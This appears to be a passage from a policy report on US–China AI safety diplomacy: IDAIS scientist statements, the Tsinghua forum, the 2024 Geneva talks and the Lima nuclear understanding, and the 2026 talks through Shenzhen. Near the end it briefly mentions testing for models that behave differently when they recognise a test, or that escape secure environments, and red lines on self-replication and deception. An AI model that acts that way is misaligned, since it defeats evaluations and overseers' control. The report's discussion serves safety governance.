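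The text states that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The two governments would probably find it easier to cooperate on misuse by non-state actors than on limits to their own programmes. Xiao Qian of CISS, writing that September, thought official cooperation should start with such misuse, though nothing shows that she took the idea from London.

The English and Chinese versions differ in places. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Some damage is now "likely" in the English version but hard to avoid in the Chinese. No recommendation depends on these differences, but the figures should match because agreed wording is the main thing IDAIS produces.

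### A signed text or an open programme

IDAIS invites a small group and discusses only extreme risks, while the forum covers many subjects and does not require participants to agree on a text. The Shanghai statement has 32 signatories, so officials can see which Chinese and Western experts support its demands. They can seldom tell this from the forum's reports.

IDAIS has the disadvantage of leaving out much of what many governments care about. In a UN consultation in 2026, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Tsinghua forum's recent programmes are closer to the governments' priorities. Even some IDAIS signatories want a wider agenda. Bengio and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who signed in Venice, both signed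 a March 2026 declaration from The Elders, a group of former leaders, that AI safety must also cover social, political and economic effects. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* recommends running broad conferences and specialised dialogues side by side, which is roughly what Tsinghua's scholars are doing, intentionally or not.

### People in both channels

Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, is the most important documented link between IDAIS and the forum. He signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements but not the Oxford one, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Fu Ying signed the same three, which also connects IDAIS to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue she helped found. Xiao Qian and Yang Bin, the other I-AIIG leaders active at the forum, are not on any of the four lists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua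 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders in its text, so it is unclear whether Xue and Fu signed again.

Several speakers have also taken part in both the forum and the dialogues. Bengio addressed the forum in Hong Kong seven weeks after the Oxford meeting, and Russell spoke in Melbourne. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Gao Qiqi both spoke in the Hong Kong session on frontier safety and signed the Shanghai statement in 2025.

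Their institutions have also worked together, but on other events. In July 2025, I-AIIG, CISS, Concordia AI and the Oxford initiative that later co-hosted IDAIS in London were among the hosts of a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crises. I-AIIG also helped with a Geneva roundtable on catastrophic risks that year, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable*. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was another partner in the roundtable. Russell represented the association at a 2026 meeting in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). In March 2026, Heide took a Safe AI Forum delegation to Tsinghua, where Yao's college hosted it.

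No source shows that the organisers of IDAIS and the forum have planned anything jointly or shared a text. Xue could easily have carried ideas from one to the other, but that is an inference from his attendance.

### Do the statements matter?

Critics can object that the signatories agreed with one another before they met. Hinton and Bengio had already signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So had Zeng Yi, a Chinese signatory of the first three IDAIS texts, who had also backed a call to pause large AI experiments, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there, according to Silicon UK, but the guest list made agreement likely. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but doubts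 the extreme risks, is on none of the four lists of signatories.

The objection is weaker for people from industry. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and the proposed rules would restrict companies like theirs. But the signatures don't commit the two companies or any government to anything.

The organisers reply that they aim to inform talks between governments, not to replace them. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, though Heide has a stake in that view because he now runs the Safe AI Forum. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable than politicians with uncertainty and scrutiny, and points to the UN's climate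 panel. That comparison overstates IDAIS's standing, because governments set up the climate panel and approve its summaries. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes a closer comparison with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

There is good evidence that the scientists reach officials. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. The Shanghai signatories included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and standards.

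There is less evidence that officials then used the statements. Zhang Ya-Qin has said that governments, including China's, did so, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), but he is a convenor of the dialogues. ITU also credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing official negotiations. The clearest parallel is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025, which has red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and biological risks. It closely matches the Beijing and Venice statements, and the lab was hosting IDAIS that same month, though Concordia does not credit the statements in its account. A year later, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned of threats to critical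 infrastructure and said AI must stay under human control, but it did not acknowledge any influence from IDAIS either.

The Beijing dialogue did not quickly lead to an international agreement on red lines. Eighteen months later, Tse and FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave were among the first to sign a new petition to governments for one, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. AI capabilities advanced in the meantime, and the London statement describes systems that can carry out offensive cyber operations and give substantial help with virology protocols. These abilities are very close to what the Beijing red lines on cyberattacks and weapons were meant to rule out, but the London statement does not mention red lines.

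## Official US–China talks on AI since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another session until September 2026. In between, the two countries' presidents reached a short understanding about nuclear weapons. These official (Track 1) talks are the best place to look for signs of whether the unofficial channels have affected policy.

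### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to set up the talks when they met in California on 15 November 2023. The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

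The governments had agreed on a broad agenda covering areas of concern and their domestic approaches to AI risks and governance, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems, according to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024). Afterwards, the White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry also called the meeting constructive, but said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Neither government announced an agreement.

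Ryan Hass of Brookings was much harsher in the institution's podcast from Geneva in July 2026, calling the 2024 talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. Hass did not attend the talks, and his guest, Edelman, also spoke secondhand, saying only that the meeting "didn't go great, as I understand".

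The two governments' statements are the closest we have to participants' accounts, and they are more positive. But diplomats call most meetings constructive, and the rest of the statements supports Hass. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse, and the Chinese about export controls. Xu and Sun, who called the meeting "a crucial step", were not delegates either, and wrote three weeks later, when a second round still seemed likely.

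That round never took place. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes a two-year freeze in direct official contact on AI safety. The mismatch in Geneva probably made both governments less eager to return, and Biden's departure from office eight months later may also have contributed, but both explanations are inferred from the timing.

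### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the final decision to use them. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports an incoming attack, a second system ranks the possible responses, and the president has ten minutes to choose one. This would satisfy the wording because a human made the decision, even if both systems were wrong and nobody had time to check them. American policy was already broader, since the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

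The understanding also doesn't define "human control". It has no means of verification, does not cover conventional weapons, and does not apply to Russia, Britain or France. According to Concordia AI, Sun Chenghao of CISS proposed in May 2026 to build on it by bringing in the other nuclear powers and the UN, and by working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. That would be much harder than agreeing on the Lima sentence, because each side would have to discuss how its own command systems work.

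### The talks resume, this time under trade officials

After President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want a wider agenda, having called before the summit for a "race to the top" on safety.

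Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In September the two countries' economic teams met in the United States for their eighth round of trade consultations and held their first dialogue on AI under that arrangement, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Beijing News' *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

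Xi made a state visit to Washington days later, on 23–25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the presidents agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with "the next round to be held in November". China was apparently counting the session in the trade talks as the first round, since it called November's the "next".

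The two governments don't use the same name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua, however, wrote "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration prefers the new term for AI in general, but many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. It could therefore be unclear whether an agreement on "super intelligence" covers ordinary AI, such as the AI in a drone.

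Little of the preparation for November was public. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Two weeks later the governments were still discussing whether AI cooperation could be among the results of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, spoke by video with Bessent and the US trade representative on 6 November. The Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) includes a complaint about recent American trade restrictions but does not mention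 AI.

A few days before leaving for China, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI systems and create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda was modest and fairly practical, and wider than the one he had given in May.

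### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. It is unclear whether officials held the promised round of the AI dialogue around the time of that meeting. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one, and neither does Bessent in the remarks Reuters reported the next day.

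In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. If both governments stand by it, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima understanding, because it also covers conventional weapons.

Bessent's account of the agreement calls for caution because he described it in three ways during the same interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would cover a single drone strike, while the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person who approves a list of targets without examining it is still involved.

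China's own account of the meeting does not confirm any of the three versions. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This general principle does not refer specifically to military use. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

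The dispute over chips continued throughout. On the Monday before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. In September, Xiao Qian of CISS had asked both governments to avoid this kind of measure just before a meeting. The presidents met anyway and talked about AI, so such restraint was not essential for a summit. It may still matter for technical talks, which need more cooperation from the officials involved.

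Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Are the official talks worth having?

At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a practical reason for official talks that applies mainly to China (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He said Chinese institutions take approval "from the top" as a sign that they may engage on the subject, so even a limited dialogue can make other contacts possible. He suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which each side gives limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and shares more over time.

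At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued for technical exchanges. Specialists could compare ways to test whether people might lose control of a system, and ways to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They could also discuss how to build secure test environments that such models cannot escape. Neither country would have to accept a binding limit on its AI development. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

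Some former American officials put more weight on what Washington could learn. They argue that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible. Chan's piecemeal approach partly addresses this, since discussing public incidents reveals few secrets.

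James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more doubtful. He said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries perceive the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He would discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. His objection applies more to ambitious agreements than to the talks themselves, and Sheehan's proposals largely avoid it.

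Chinese experts mostly support the talks but want limits on them. Concordia AI reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions. First, exchanges must be reciprocal, and China would not accept a place in risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States had defined alone. Second, the talks should stick to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control, because "AI security" could otherwise become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. Third, the two countries should not exclude poorer countries from global governance. The third condition is hard to combine with the second, since many poorer countries care most about access to AI, which a narrow agenda on extreme risks would leave out.

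The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, is more willing to see the two powers lead. In a May 2026 essay, it argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to bring other countries towards an effective framework.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. But hawks in both capitals could use his argument, and if each government believes its safety depends on staying ahead, it will be reluctant to share test results that might help the other catch up.

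The choice of officials makes this harder. National security staff and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, while the treasury secretary has been the main American spokesman on AI talks in 2026, and the first session of those talks was part of the trade consultations. This arrangement has advantages, because the trade teams meet often, have direct access to both presidents and have kept talking through serious disputes. A hotline is also easier to agree on when the negotiators can settle other business at the same time.

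The main drawback is that negotiators could trade AI safety for concessions on other issues. A Chinese negotiator might offer progress on incident reporting in return for looser chip controls, and an American might hold back a technical meeting to win a concession on tariffs. Finance and trade officials also don't run nuclear forces or test models, so they would need defence officials to make the military understanding work and specialists to decide what information should pass through the incident channel. Sheehan's technical exchanges would need similar people, whoever chairs the talks.

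At the October event, Chan and Sheehan agreed that November's goals should be a structured, continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible. The presidents had already endorsed both in September, so the remaining work was to set a schedule and name the people who would answer the hotline.

### Did unofficial talks influence the governments?

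The dialogue between CISS and Brookings had been running for four years when Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold official talks. In April 2024, weeks before the Geneva talks, the organisers wrote that they had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Their account does not establish whether the dialogue had that effect.

In its April article, Brookings proposed topics for the official talks, putting military AI first, followed by attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and AI-generated disinformation. The governments' agenda for Geneva covered advanced systems and national approaches to governance, but did not explicitly include military AI. The two agendas overlap somewhat on safety, but any two governments starting talks on AI in 2024 would probably have chosen that subject.

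The CISS–Brookings dialogue is more likely to have influenced the nuclear understanding. The two teams had published the same principle, in similar words, seven months before the presidents endorsed it. Officials in both countries could have learned of it from the dialogue's observers and summary reports.

However, the United States had its own policy on human control by 2022, so American officials did not need a think tank to suggest it. Influence is more plausible on the Chinese side, where the dialogue could have shown officials that Chinese security scholars were comfortable with the principle. Concordia AI says the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement, but its only evidence is that the talks came first, which would equally support crediting Brookings and CISS.

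The resemblance is stronger in 2026, as this comparison shows.

| Subject | Earlier unofficial work | Official step | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | CISS and Brookings teams publish a shared view, April 2024 | Biden and Xi endorse the principle, November 2024 | US policy from 2022 |
| Misuse by non-state actors | CISS–Brookings exercise, November 2025; IDAIS London statement, April 2026 | Bessent names it as the aim of the talks, May 2026 | Governments' own alarm about AI-assisted hacking |
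| Incident channel | Xiao proposes communication mechanisms, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a channel, September 2026 | Existing crisis hotlines |
| Testing of AI systems | Xiao proposes exchanges on safety evaluation, May 2026 | Bessent says the two countries will share testing methods, November 2026 | Work by companies and national safety institutes |

On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao published proposals for technical exchanges on evaluation, scenario exercises, work on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Within six months, the technical exchanges and incident communication had become official aims. This is the closest match between the unofficial work and the official agenda, and Xiao's position at CISS gives her better access to officials than most scholars have. But these are also the obvious modest steps for two rivals that want to reduce risk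 without limiting themselves, and Americans such as Sheehan arrived at similar ideas.

Events gave both governments their own reasons to act. The Chinese think tank essay from May cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast AI capabilities are advancing. A government worried about such a model would consider the risk of misuse by hackers and terrorists even if it had not read the scientists' London statement.

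People from the unofficial channels argued publicly for cooperation before the talks resumed. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of official talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Concordia thinks such views help shape the debate inside China. That is likely, especially in Fu's case, but it doesn't mean that they changed a decision.

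Xu and Sun argue that unofficial talks can encourage and deepen official ones, but they caution that most participants in Track II talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. The official agenda of late 2026 is about testing and incidents, for which governments need engineers. The Tsinghua forum and IDAIS could supply more of them than the CISS–Brookings teams can.

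The forum's Singapore edition opened two weeks after the presidents' understanding in Lima, and its 2026 edition met two weeks after Shenzhen, so neither could have influenced the meeting that preceded it. The Hong Kong edition of December 2023 is the most plausible source of ideas for Geneva. It took place after the leaders had agreed to talk but five months before their delegations met, and its session on frontier safety covered much of what the governments later put on their agenda. A Chinese foreign ministry official also attended. These facts show only that the forum could have influenced the Geneva talks. Xinhua's reports on the September agreement and on Shenzhen don't mention the forum or any other unofficial dialogue, though such reports rarely credit outside advice.
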